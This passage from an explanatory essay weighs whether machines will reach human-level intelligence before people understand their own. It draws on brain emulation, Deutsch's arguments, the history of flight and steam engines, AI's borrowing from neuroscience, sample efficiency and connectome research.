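His case also draws on how animals detect movement. In a model based on weevils, the visual system delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from a neighbouring point. The result is large only when something moves from the first point to the second in about the time of the delay. In a model based on rabbits, a delayed signal blocks the response to movement in the wrong direction. Neuroscientists have argued for over half a century about which model is right, and in 2016 Alexander Borst's laboratory reported that fruit flies seem to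 combine the two. An engineer could write a working motion detector based on either model in a few lines of code.

However, these replacements work only if the engineer knows everything that matters about the circuit's function. The lobster's circuit keeps its neurons firing in the right order as the sea warms and cools, and many chemicals adjust its rhythms. A program that did all this would be much longer than one line, and the engineer would need to know a lot about the lobster to write it.

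Byrnes accepts a version of this objection for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolution stored many instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, so it would survive without a simple purpose. He thinks the neocortex is different because everything useful it does should help it learn patterns, make predictions or choose rewarding actions. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons.

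Byrnes's argument depends on the neocortex running a fairly uniform learning procedure, and the evidence from ferrets and cell types doesn't settle whether it does. Byrnes also expects engineers to understand the first two of Marr's levels before they build, meaning what problem the cortex solves and roughly which algorithm it uses. They would skip only the third, which is how neurons carry out the algorithm. Thompson needed to understand much less, because he only had to test whether a circuit worked.

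### Copying a brain part by part

The economist Robin Hanson defends a different shortcut, whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, model each type of cell, and run the models connected as the cells are in the original. Nobody has yet mapped a human brain in anything like this detail, but Hanson's argument is about what would happen if someone did.

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson points out that brains process signals, and that any device that does this must keep its signals separate from most of what else happens inside it. A radio would be useless if the programme changed whenever its case warmed up. An emulation of a brain would therefore only have to reproduce how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, which is a tiny fraction of the brain's physical detail. As evidence, Hanson notes that people can still think fairly well after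 a knock on the head or with drugs in their blood, and that 200,000 people then had artificial ears, none of which simulated a natural ear in full.

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks emulation works for computers because people designed them. A computer's specification states which details another machine has to copy. The brain evolved without a specification, so modellers would have to guess, and small errors might grow as they do in a weather forecast. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee adds that artificial ears are a poor example, because engineers knew how to turn sound into electrical signals long before they built one. He also objects that finding the brain's important signals requires understanding it in some detail. Hanson answered that he needs good models of each cell type but no theory of how the whole brain works.

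Thompson's circuit supports Lee's point. Someone who copied only its logic and wiring would have missed whatever its disconnected cells were doing, so an evolved device doesn't always keep its signals separate. But that circuit evolved on a single chip in one laboratory. Brains have to work in bodies of different sizes, through fevers and minor injuries, and those conditions should favour the kind of separation Hanson describes, though nobody knows how complete it is.

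Lee's other example was proteins. Biologists knew the chemistry of their parts well, but he thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Lee's forecast was too pessimistic, but AlphaFold 2 didn't use Hanson's method. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding step by step, and biologists still don't fully understand how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 is therefore better evidence for premise 2 than for whole brain emulation.

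A successful brain emulation would support the claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own, if nobody could yet explain how the original brain thinks. It would not show whether brains and machines arrive at the same mechanism independently, because it would copy the brain's mechanism by design.

### The case that theory has to come first

Deutsch accepts that computers can think, because of the universality of computation, but he argues that nobody can program one to do so without first understanding how thinking works. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from other animals. Nobody can list in advance the explanations a mind will create, so a programmer can't specify the correct outputs and work towards them, and has to know what kind of process creates explanations. Deutsch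 thinks the philosopher Karl Popper described this process in outline, as guessing and then criticising the guesses, but that nobody knows how to turn it into a program. *If You Can’t Program It, You Haven’t Understood It* takes its title from Deutsch's maxim.

Evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it produced people without a theory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from a population of simulated apes. His main objections are that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might produce a society that suppresses new ideas. Neither objection implies that the experiment would fail. *If You Can't Program It* adds the practical objection that evolutionary algorithms don't reproduce what natural selection does, because nobody understands natural selection well enough to program it. That may be true of open-ended evolution, but Thompson's algorithm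 found a circuit nobody could have designed.

Deutsch also argues that the answer can't be very complicated, because it must lie in the relatively few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. He suggests that only one idea may be missing. But if blind variation produced such a small change once, engineers might find something similar by searching, provided they could first build the equivalent of an ape's brain.

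Trained systems are a more direct test. In 2012, Deutsch thought nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Since then, language models have learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems, although nobody had a theory of how to do these things that was good enough to write as a program. Building a machine that does something people do by thinking therefore does not always require a theory of how to do it.

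Proofs are a particular problem for Deutsch's argument. A program can check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before, so developers can reward a system for producing proofs that they couldn't have specified in advance. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were new to them.

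In his later writing, Deutsch distinguishes such systems more sharply from an AGI. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he says that training a program to meet a testable objective "will have to be dropped". He argues that chess programs improved because programmers confined them ever more narrowly to moves that lead to a win. An AGI could decide to play for beauty, refuse to play, or invent a new game. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and even that AI is the opposite of AGI.

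The description fits chess programs better than language models. Training a model to predict text made it able to do many more things. But Deutsch's point about objectives still holds in a narrower form. A proof checker can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and scientists don't have a comparable checker for explanations. If choosing good problems is an essential part of human thinking, and no measurable objective leads to it, training alone won't reproduce human thinking.

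In 2019 Deutsch also thought that any testing during the creation of an AGI might be counterproductive, which made his view hard to refute. He has since accepted a test of a finished system. In a public conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman in Berlin in September 2025, he agreed that a model would convince him if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

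Deutsch's position also shows that someone can accept that intelligence works the same way in brains and machines, yet deny that machines will have it before humans understand it. His 2019 essay goes well beyond the weakest grade of universality, because it holds that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. But he thinks engineers have to understand this shared method before they can build a machine that uses it.

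### Machines that came before their theories

People who expect intelligent machines to arrive before humans understand their own intelligence often cite flight. In the 1890s the French engineer Clément Ader built steam-powered aircraft with bat-like wings. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, credits him with several hundred metres of flight, but most historians accept only an uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres in 1890. Robitzski uses Ader to argue against imitating the brain too closely, and quotes LeCun's advice to take inspiration from biology without copying it.

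The Wright brothers relied on measurement. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from the formula engineers used at the time:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

Here *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant that engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights' measurements put *k* at about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with *C* at 0.5, the old value gives 300 pounds of lift and the new one gives 198. In late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings to find how *C* varied. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

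The Wrights knew how much lift their wings gave, but they had no theory of why. Martin Kutta had calculated the lift of one kind of wing in 1902, and in 1906 Nikolai Zhukovsky published the general theorem that now carries both their names:

lift per metre of wing = ρ × *V* × Γ

Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* is the wing's speed through it, and Γ is the circulation, the net flow of air round the wing that results from air moving faster above it than below. The Wrights used neither man's work, but they still needed careful measurements. Flight is therefore an example of building with partial knowledge, before having a full theory.

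The theorem assumes a steady flow, so it explains a gliding bird much better than a hovering insect. Engineers' standard formulas predicted too little lift to keep many insects in the air. In 1996 Charles Ellington and colleagues used smoke and a large mechanical model of a hawkmoth to show that a spinning tube of air above the front edge of each wing provides the extra lift. Three years later Michael Dickinson and colleagues measured the forces on robotic fruit-fly wings in a tank of oil, and found further effects from the way the wings rotate at the end of each stroke. By then, aeroplanes had been flying for more than 90 years. Both teams used machines to find these explanations, so building something first may help people understand the natural version later.

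Steam engines preceded their theory by even longer. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the pressure of the atmosphere pushed the piston down and worked a pump. Newcomen could build on earlier experiments with vacuums and air pressure, but nobody could tell him how much work a given amount of heat could do. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. In the form that later physicists gave it:

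maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

With steam at 373 degrees above absolute zero (100 °C) and cooling water at 293 degrees (20 °C), no engine can turn more than 21% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed about 1%. Carnot reached his result while he still believed that heat was a fluid.

### Theories that came before their machines

Physicists explained how a nuclear reactor would work before they built one. Uranium atoms release two or three neutrons when they split, but many escape or get absorbed. Suppose each fission causes *k* more on average. After 100 rounds, 1,000 fissions per round become 366 if *k* is 0.99, and about 2,700 if it is 1.01. A pile of uranium with *k* below 1 is useless as a source of power, however close to 1 it gets. The first reactor needed about 350 tonnes of very pure graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. Nobody would have put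 all that together without a theory of what it would do.

Radio also began with theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances should travel through space as waves, at a speed he calculated from electrical measurements to be close to that of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending signals with them by the mid-1890s. In 1901 Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic, which theory could not yet explain, because radio waves should travel in straight lines and miss a receiver beyond the horizon. The next year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside suggested that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves, and in the 1920s Edward Appleton confirmed that the layer exists.

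These cases suggest that builders can get ahead of theory when an imperfect version works well enough to improve on. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all its heat but still pumped water out of mines, and a glider with a slightly better wing flew slightly further. A reactor that is nearly right gives no power, so its builders needed a theory to know what to measure along the way.

Training a neural network also depends on measuring partial success, since it proceeds by small reductions in error. Partial success is easy to measure when the task is predicting text, but Deutsch in effect denies that it can be measured when the task is creating explanations. If he is right, people would need to explain that part of cognition before they could build it, as with the nuclear reactor and unlike the steam engine.

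### Aeroplanes and the Moon

Partial success can also mislead. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He expects today's methods to keep improving and to transform the economy and daily life, as aeroplanes did. But he argues that no improvement would get an aeroplane to the Moon, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He thinks human-level intelligence is a long way off and likewise requires an invention nobody has made yet.

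Brooks is right about aeroplanes. By the Kutta–Zhukovsky theorem, lift is proportional to the density of the air, so a wing produces none in space. But he doesn't identify a comparable resource in AI, one that current methods depend on and that runs out before they reach human level. Without that, his analogy describes a possibility but gives no reason to think it is true. Continued progress can't refute it either, because he expects current methods to keep improving anyway.

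A commenter on his essay also pointed out that, unlike the path from the Earth to the Moon, the path from today's AI to a human mind has many useful systems along it, and engineers might learn something from each about the next. The warning still matters for the claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own, because machines could outperform people at a growing list of tasks and still lack something that human thinking requires.

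### What the examples can show

Flight and steam prove that people can build a machine before they have the theory that explains it. They don't show how often this happens, because the people who cite them choose cases that suit their argument. Brooks admits that he held his belief about AI first and then looked for an analogy. More examples are easy to find for either side. Bayer was selling aspirin by 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. With the laser, the theory came first. Albert Einstein described the principle behind it in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960.

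Most of these examples also don't test the order claim, which compares a machine with people's understanding of a natural ability, not of the machine itself. Steam engines and radios didn't imitate anything that scientists were trying to explain in nature. Insect flight, the synthesis of urea and sonar are proper comparisons. Engineers were detecting submarines by echo before 1920, but Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed only around 1940 that bats find their way by echoes. Fritz Haber turned nitrogen from the air into ammonia in 1909, and biochemists are still working out exactly how bacteria do it.

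For DNA copying, the explanation came first. In 1956 Arthur Kornberg isolated an enzyme that copies DNA. Kary Mullis devised the polymerase chain reaction, which uses the same kind of enzyme to copy DNA in a test tube, in the 1980s. More of the cases here are machine-first, but this sample is hand-picked too. To make a fair count, a historian would have to list natural abilities by a fixed rule and decide what counts as matching and explaining each one before looking up the dates.

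## What AI has taken from neuroscience and what it has done without

The claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own can be true even if engineers borrow from neuroscience, but not if they have to wait until neuroscientists have explained human thinking. The history of AI gives some idea of how much engineers depend on brain research.

Borrowing from neuroscience goes back to the first modern computers. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote the report that set out the design most later computers follow. According to The Transmitter, he spent a chapter on whether the design was enough like a brain, and the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper on nerve cells.

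### From cats to convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Neurons they called simple cells responded to light in one small part of the scene, and many responded most strongly to a bar or edge at a particular angle. In 1962 they described complex cells, which also responded best to a particular angle but kept responding when the bar or edge shifted slightly. They suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in slightly different places.

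The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a program, the Neocognitron, in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind detect a pattern in a small patch of the picture. Units in the second respond if any of several neighbouring detectors responds, so the program still recognises a handwritten 4 when it moves a little. Later layers combine strokes into corners and corners into whole characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits. Such networks, called convolutional networks, dominated computer vision after 2012, once researchers had fast enough chips and enough labelled photographs.

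Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, accepts that studies of vision inspired convolutional networks but points out that their designers contradicted the biology from the start. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells varied in shape, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In a convolutional network, sets of units use identical weights and differ only in which patch of the input they process.

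This departure from biology greatly reduced the number of weights the network had to learn. LeCun's first layer had 768 units, each connected to a patch of 5 by 5 points. If each unit had its own weights, the layer would have had to learn 768 × 25 = 19,200. Because the units were divided into 12 sets, and all the units in a set used the same weights, it had to learn only 12 × 25 = 300.

Engineers have since found that they can drop most of the borrowed structure too. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google classified pictures with a transformer, a design that assumes very little about how neighbouring patches relate. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when they trained it on 1.3 million photographs. It did as well or better when they first trained it on about 300 million, so enough data could replace the idea from the cat's cortex, which had let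 networks learn from fewer pictures.

### Where transformers came from

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the design in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It scores how well the token's query matches the key of each token it can see, then turns the scores *s* into weights that add up to 1:

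weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*), summed over all the tokens it can see

The output is the average of the values, using these weights. Suppose the input is "Anna dropped the vase and it". If "it" scores 2 for "vase", 0 for "Anna" and far below 0 for everything else, the weights are about 0.88 for "vase" and 0.12 for "Anna". The model's representation of "it" then draws mostly on the value for "vase".

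"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives an engineering reason for the design. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. With attention, a chip can process all the words of a training text at once. The paper cites work on machine learning and language processing but no neuroscience.

The word "attention" comes from a translation system that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published in 2014. Bengio suggested the name. In a message that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that he had partly been thinking of English exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the original and his translation. The invention therefore drew partly on his memory of translating, and not on any experiment on brains.

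Zador and colleagues give a different origin, describing attention networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. The works they cite include a 1998 model of how conspicuous objects attract the eye and a 2010 network that combined several glimpses of a picture. Both drew on research into vision, but the 2017 paper cites neither. Transformers do use an older idea from neuroscience, since they are built from simple connected units. In *Science* in 2019, Ullman called deep networks a highly reductionist model of the circuits in the cortex.

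### What citations can measure

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a large database of papers to trace what AI researchers have cited since 1950. Early researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while recent ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The paper also finds that AI relies less and less on psychology and cognitive science. Psychology's share peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990, according to one blogger's reading of the paper's chart in *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024).

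Research on language processing shows a similar narrowing. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers. Computer science received about 54% of the citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Psychology received 2.6% over the whole period. Neuroscience was not one of the 23 fields in the classification the paper used, so these figures don't measure its influence directly.

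Gershman argues that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Even temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto developed while thinking about animals, fits his account. They had largely the same animal data in 1981 as in 1990, but could explain it well only after they had worked out the engineering problem. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports, however, that since the 1990s, neuroscience papers involving AI have influenced a narrower range of the field than other neuroscience papers.

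A commentary in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section points out that citations can miss ideas that people carry from one field to another. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and Hassabis wrote his doctoral thesis on memory and imagination in the brain. Researchers also stop citing ideas that everyone knows, so few recent papers on convolutional networks mention the experiments on cats. Citation counts are better evidence about current practice, and they suggest that most AI researchers don't consult new research on minds or brains.

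### What AI may still need

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued that engineers should study the brain because it is the only existing proof that human-level intelligence is possible. They expected this research to supply new algorithms and help engineers judge existing ones. If a known algorithm turns up in the brain, that is a reason to think it belongs in a general intelligence.

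Zador wrote a white paper with Bengio, LeCun, Jeff Hawkins (who founded the company Numenta to study the cortex) and others. They mainly claim that neuroscience would speed up progress in AI, but they also think it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence. That inspiration could still fall far short of a full explanation of human thinking.

"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes an "embodied Turing test", which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a particular animal's. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. The paper argues that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perceiving and moving, so most of the work of building a general intelligence lies in matching animals. It answers the objection that aircraft designers don't study birds by pointing out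 that they aren't trying to match birds. If they wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would be wise to study how birds do it.

Hawkins goes further in his own book, *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that the cortex consists of roughly 150,000 columns of cells, and that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where on the object its information comes from. Suppose someone reaches into a bag and touches a cup. The column for one fingertip detects a curved surface, which could belong to a cup, a bowl or a ball. The column for another detects a handle, and the columns in effect vote until they settle on the cup. Hawkins thinks that machines will need these principles to be truly intelligent, and that engineers must therefore understand what the cortex does first. His theory relies on Mountcastle's still unsettled proposal that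 the whole cortex performs one basic operation.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side. He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods using much more computing power eventually overtake those programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened with the board game Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

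In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", such as people's ideas about space or objects. He recommends building in only general methods for discovering such things. He doesn't mention neuroscience, though people often treat the essay as an argument against learning from the brain, and a learning rule copied from the cortex could be one of those general methods. He also accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution, which engineers got from studies of the visual cortex.

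Sutton doesn't think language models follow his advice very well either. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He added that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, which is close to what Zador and colleagues believe.

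### The record to late 2026

Zador and colleagues first released their paper in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They wrote that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense, and that a growing number of researchers doubted that larger versions of existing systems would overcome such limits.

Since then, models have improved very quickly on tasks that take people a long time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with an estimate of at least 16 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than that.

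Progress in mathematics was faster still. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

As far as developers have disclosed, these gains came from larger transformers, more data, more computing time for each answer and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Reinforcement learning has roots in animal psychology, but engineers had borrowed those ideas by the 1980s. None of these methods depended on a recent discovery about the brain, though companies keep many details secret and could have used others that did.

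The order of events also counts against the idea that engineers must match animals first. Models reached research mathematics although nobody has built anything like an artificial beaver. Zador and colleagues could answer that the models took a shortcut by learning from text whose writers already had bodies and common sense. That may be true, but it would still mean that engineers didn't have to match animals first. Deutsch's point about objectives is a better reply, since most of these tests have answers that someone can check.

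### Learning from less data

Language models train on far more than the 100 million or so words that a child hears by the age of 12. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, reports that developers train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 11 to 30 trillion words, or 110,000 to 300,000 times as many as the child hears.

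The post argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons, since children also see, touch and move. The eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds. Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child receives about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the model gets from text. Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind are just as intelligent, although they lack nearly all of this visual information. The quantity of visual data is therefore unlikely to explain why children need so few words.

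The post's argument about prior knowledge is stronger. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids spikes. Most finished in under two minutes. When the researchers changed the graphics so that players could no longer tell what the objects were, players took more than 20 minutes. An untrained network starts every game with no more prior knowledge than those players could use. Some human knowledge may come from simple innate biases. In 2012 Ullman and colleagues showed that a program could learn to recognise hands in unlabelled videos if it started by detecting things that make other things move, as babies seem to do.

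Models that have already learned a lot also pick up new tasks more quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar games that have no instructions but that people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored about 0.5%. That September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information.

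The post also points to size, since larger models need less data. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest current models have weights. But the formula researchers commonly use to relate size to data suggests that this explains little. In a corrected version, for a model with *N* weights that has read *D* tokens:

prediction error = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

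DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the last two terms come to about 0.16. For a model with infinitely many weights, the middle term would be zero, and the model could reach the same error with about 190 billion tokens. That reduces the data only about sevenfold, while the gap is more than 100,000-fold. The formula may not hold so far outside the range where researchers tested it, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to close the gap.

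Better algorithms could close more of the gap. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, beat a human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It did very badly on some games that require long exploration for rare rewards. The post's author expects engineers to close most of the remaining gap with known techniques and more computing. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm that nobody has found yet. He points out that no existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours.

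If Byrnes is right, neuroscience might supply the missing algorithm, though engineers might also find it on their own. They need it most where data is scarce, such as in a new branch of science, because a machine with plentiful data can match people without learning as efficiently as they do.

### Continual learning, energy and bodily skill

People keep learning throughout their lives, but developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. Training a network on a new task alone tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced this problem by using the idea from neuroscience that brains protect the connections old skills depend on. Their method estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and makes the more important weights harder to change.

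A simpler remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. The hippocampus seems to do something similar when it replays past experiences during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced replay for simulated robots by 1992, to get more use out of each experience, so engineers have found at least one likely part of the solution without copying the brain. The LessWrong post still describes continual learning as unsolved for language models.

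Brains also use much less energy. Zador and colleagues put the energy needed to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 2.1 megawatt-hours in 12 years, nearly 500 times less. But millions of people can use one trained model, while every child has to learn separately. Neurons save energy partly by firing rarely, and engineers have built chips that imitate this. Gershman suggested that Harvard's Kempner Institute limit its researchers' computing to the power of a light bulb if it really wanted AI inspired by biology, but the institute didn't take up the idea. A machine that needs a power station could still do everything human thinking does, though its energy use would make it expensive.

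Bodily skill is harder to classify. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI could not match the physical abilities of a four-year-old. Much of that ability falls outside the order claim, which is about thinking, and paralysed people think as well as anyone else. But planning how to move a sofa through a narrow door takes thought as well as muscle, and so does driving. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo trains its driving software partly in a simulator that a neural network generates. The LessWrong post suggests that the remaining problem in self-driving may be the small computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at half a byte each, while a human driver's brain has thousands of times as many connections.

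## How much of a brain, or of a trained network, has been explained

Whether machines come first also depends on how much of human thinking neuroscientists have explained. The amount of data they have collected is a poor measure of this, because they can record a lot from a system without learning how it works. One way to test whether their methods produce explanations is to try them on a system people already understand.

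### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I computer. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. With this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment or remove any of them, which nobody can do with the neurons in a human brain. They treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal, though they simulated only the start of each game.

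Engineers explain the chip as a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two small stores called registers. None of the methods pointed towards this description, as a successful one should have.

| Method | What it found | Why that didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a value between ticks of the clock | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal how it computes |
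| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games and the rest stopped only some | Each transistor does a small part of a general operation, such as addition |
| Matching each transistor's activity to the picture | A few were most active at a particular brightness of the latest pixel | None of them directly controls the brightness |
| Correlating transistors with one another | Pairs were almost independent, but large groups were not | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
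| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between regions | It also missed some influences and suggested false ones |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | They don't show what the chip does with the data |

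A few transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games, so a researcher who removed them and knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that they specialise in *Donkey Kong*. Neuroscientists risk the same mistake when an injury to one part of a brain removes one ability.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, but many of the differences should make the processor easier to analyse. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. A better objection is to the choice of tasks. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they acknowledge that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single sum. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one function, but even a simple task usually involves attention, several senses and movement.

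The experiment also left out one of the most successful methods in neuroscience, guessing a mechanism and then testing it, as researchers did with the fruit fly's heading ring. Jonas and Kording think the right guess about a brain would be reasonably easy to test, but that there are enormously many possible guesses. Their results are therefore good evidence that more data alone won't produce an explanation, but weak evidence that neuroscientists won't find one.

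The wiring map was still enough to copy the chip. With it, anyone who knew how a single transistor responds to its inputs could run the games without knowing what any group of transistors did. Hanson hopes whole brain emulation can copy a brain in the same way, without understanding it. But the method worked for the chip because every transistor follows the same known rule, while neurons follow many different rules, most of which nobody has measured.

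### From the worm to the fly

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews how close researchers are to copying a brain. Schons explains the results for general readers in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The table combines his figures for recordings with progress on connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Connectome |
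|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 50% | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% | Unfinished |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | Almost 0% | About one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain |

Even the high percentages overstate what the recordings contain. The zebrafish recordings capture about one image a second, but a neuron can fire many times in that time. According to a short summary of the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report, the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of good experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms. This is compatible with the microprocessor experiment, because more data could be enough to copy a brain but not to explain it.

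John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after tracing its neurons by hand for about a decade. Two projects, OpenWorm and BAAIWorm, have since connected simulated neurons to a simulated body. Their worms move, but Schons describes the behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another, or whether it excites or inhibits it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach others without a direct connection. So 40 years after White's map, nobody can fully explain or copy a nervous system of 302 neurons.

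The fruit fly's connectome came much later but has already led to more successful models. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years of work.

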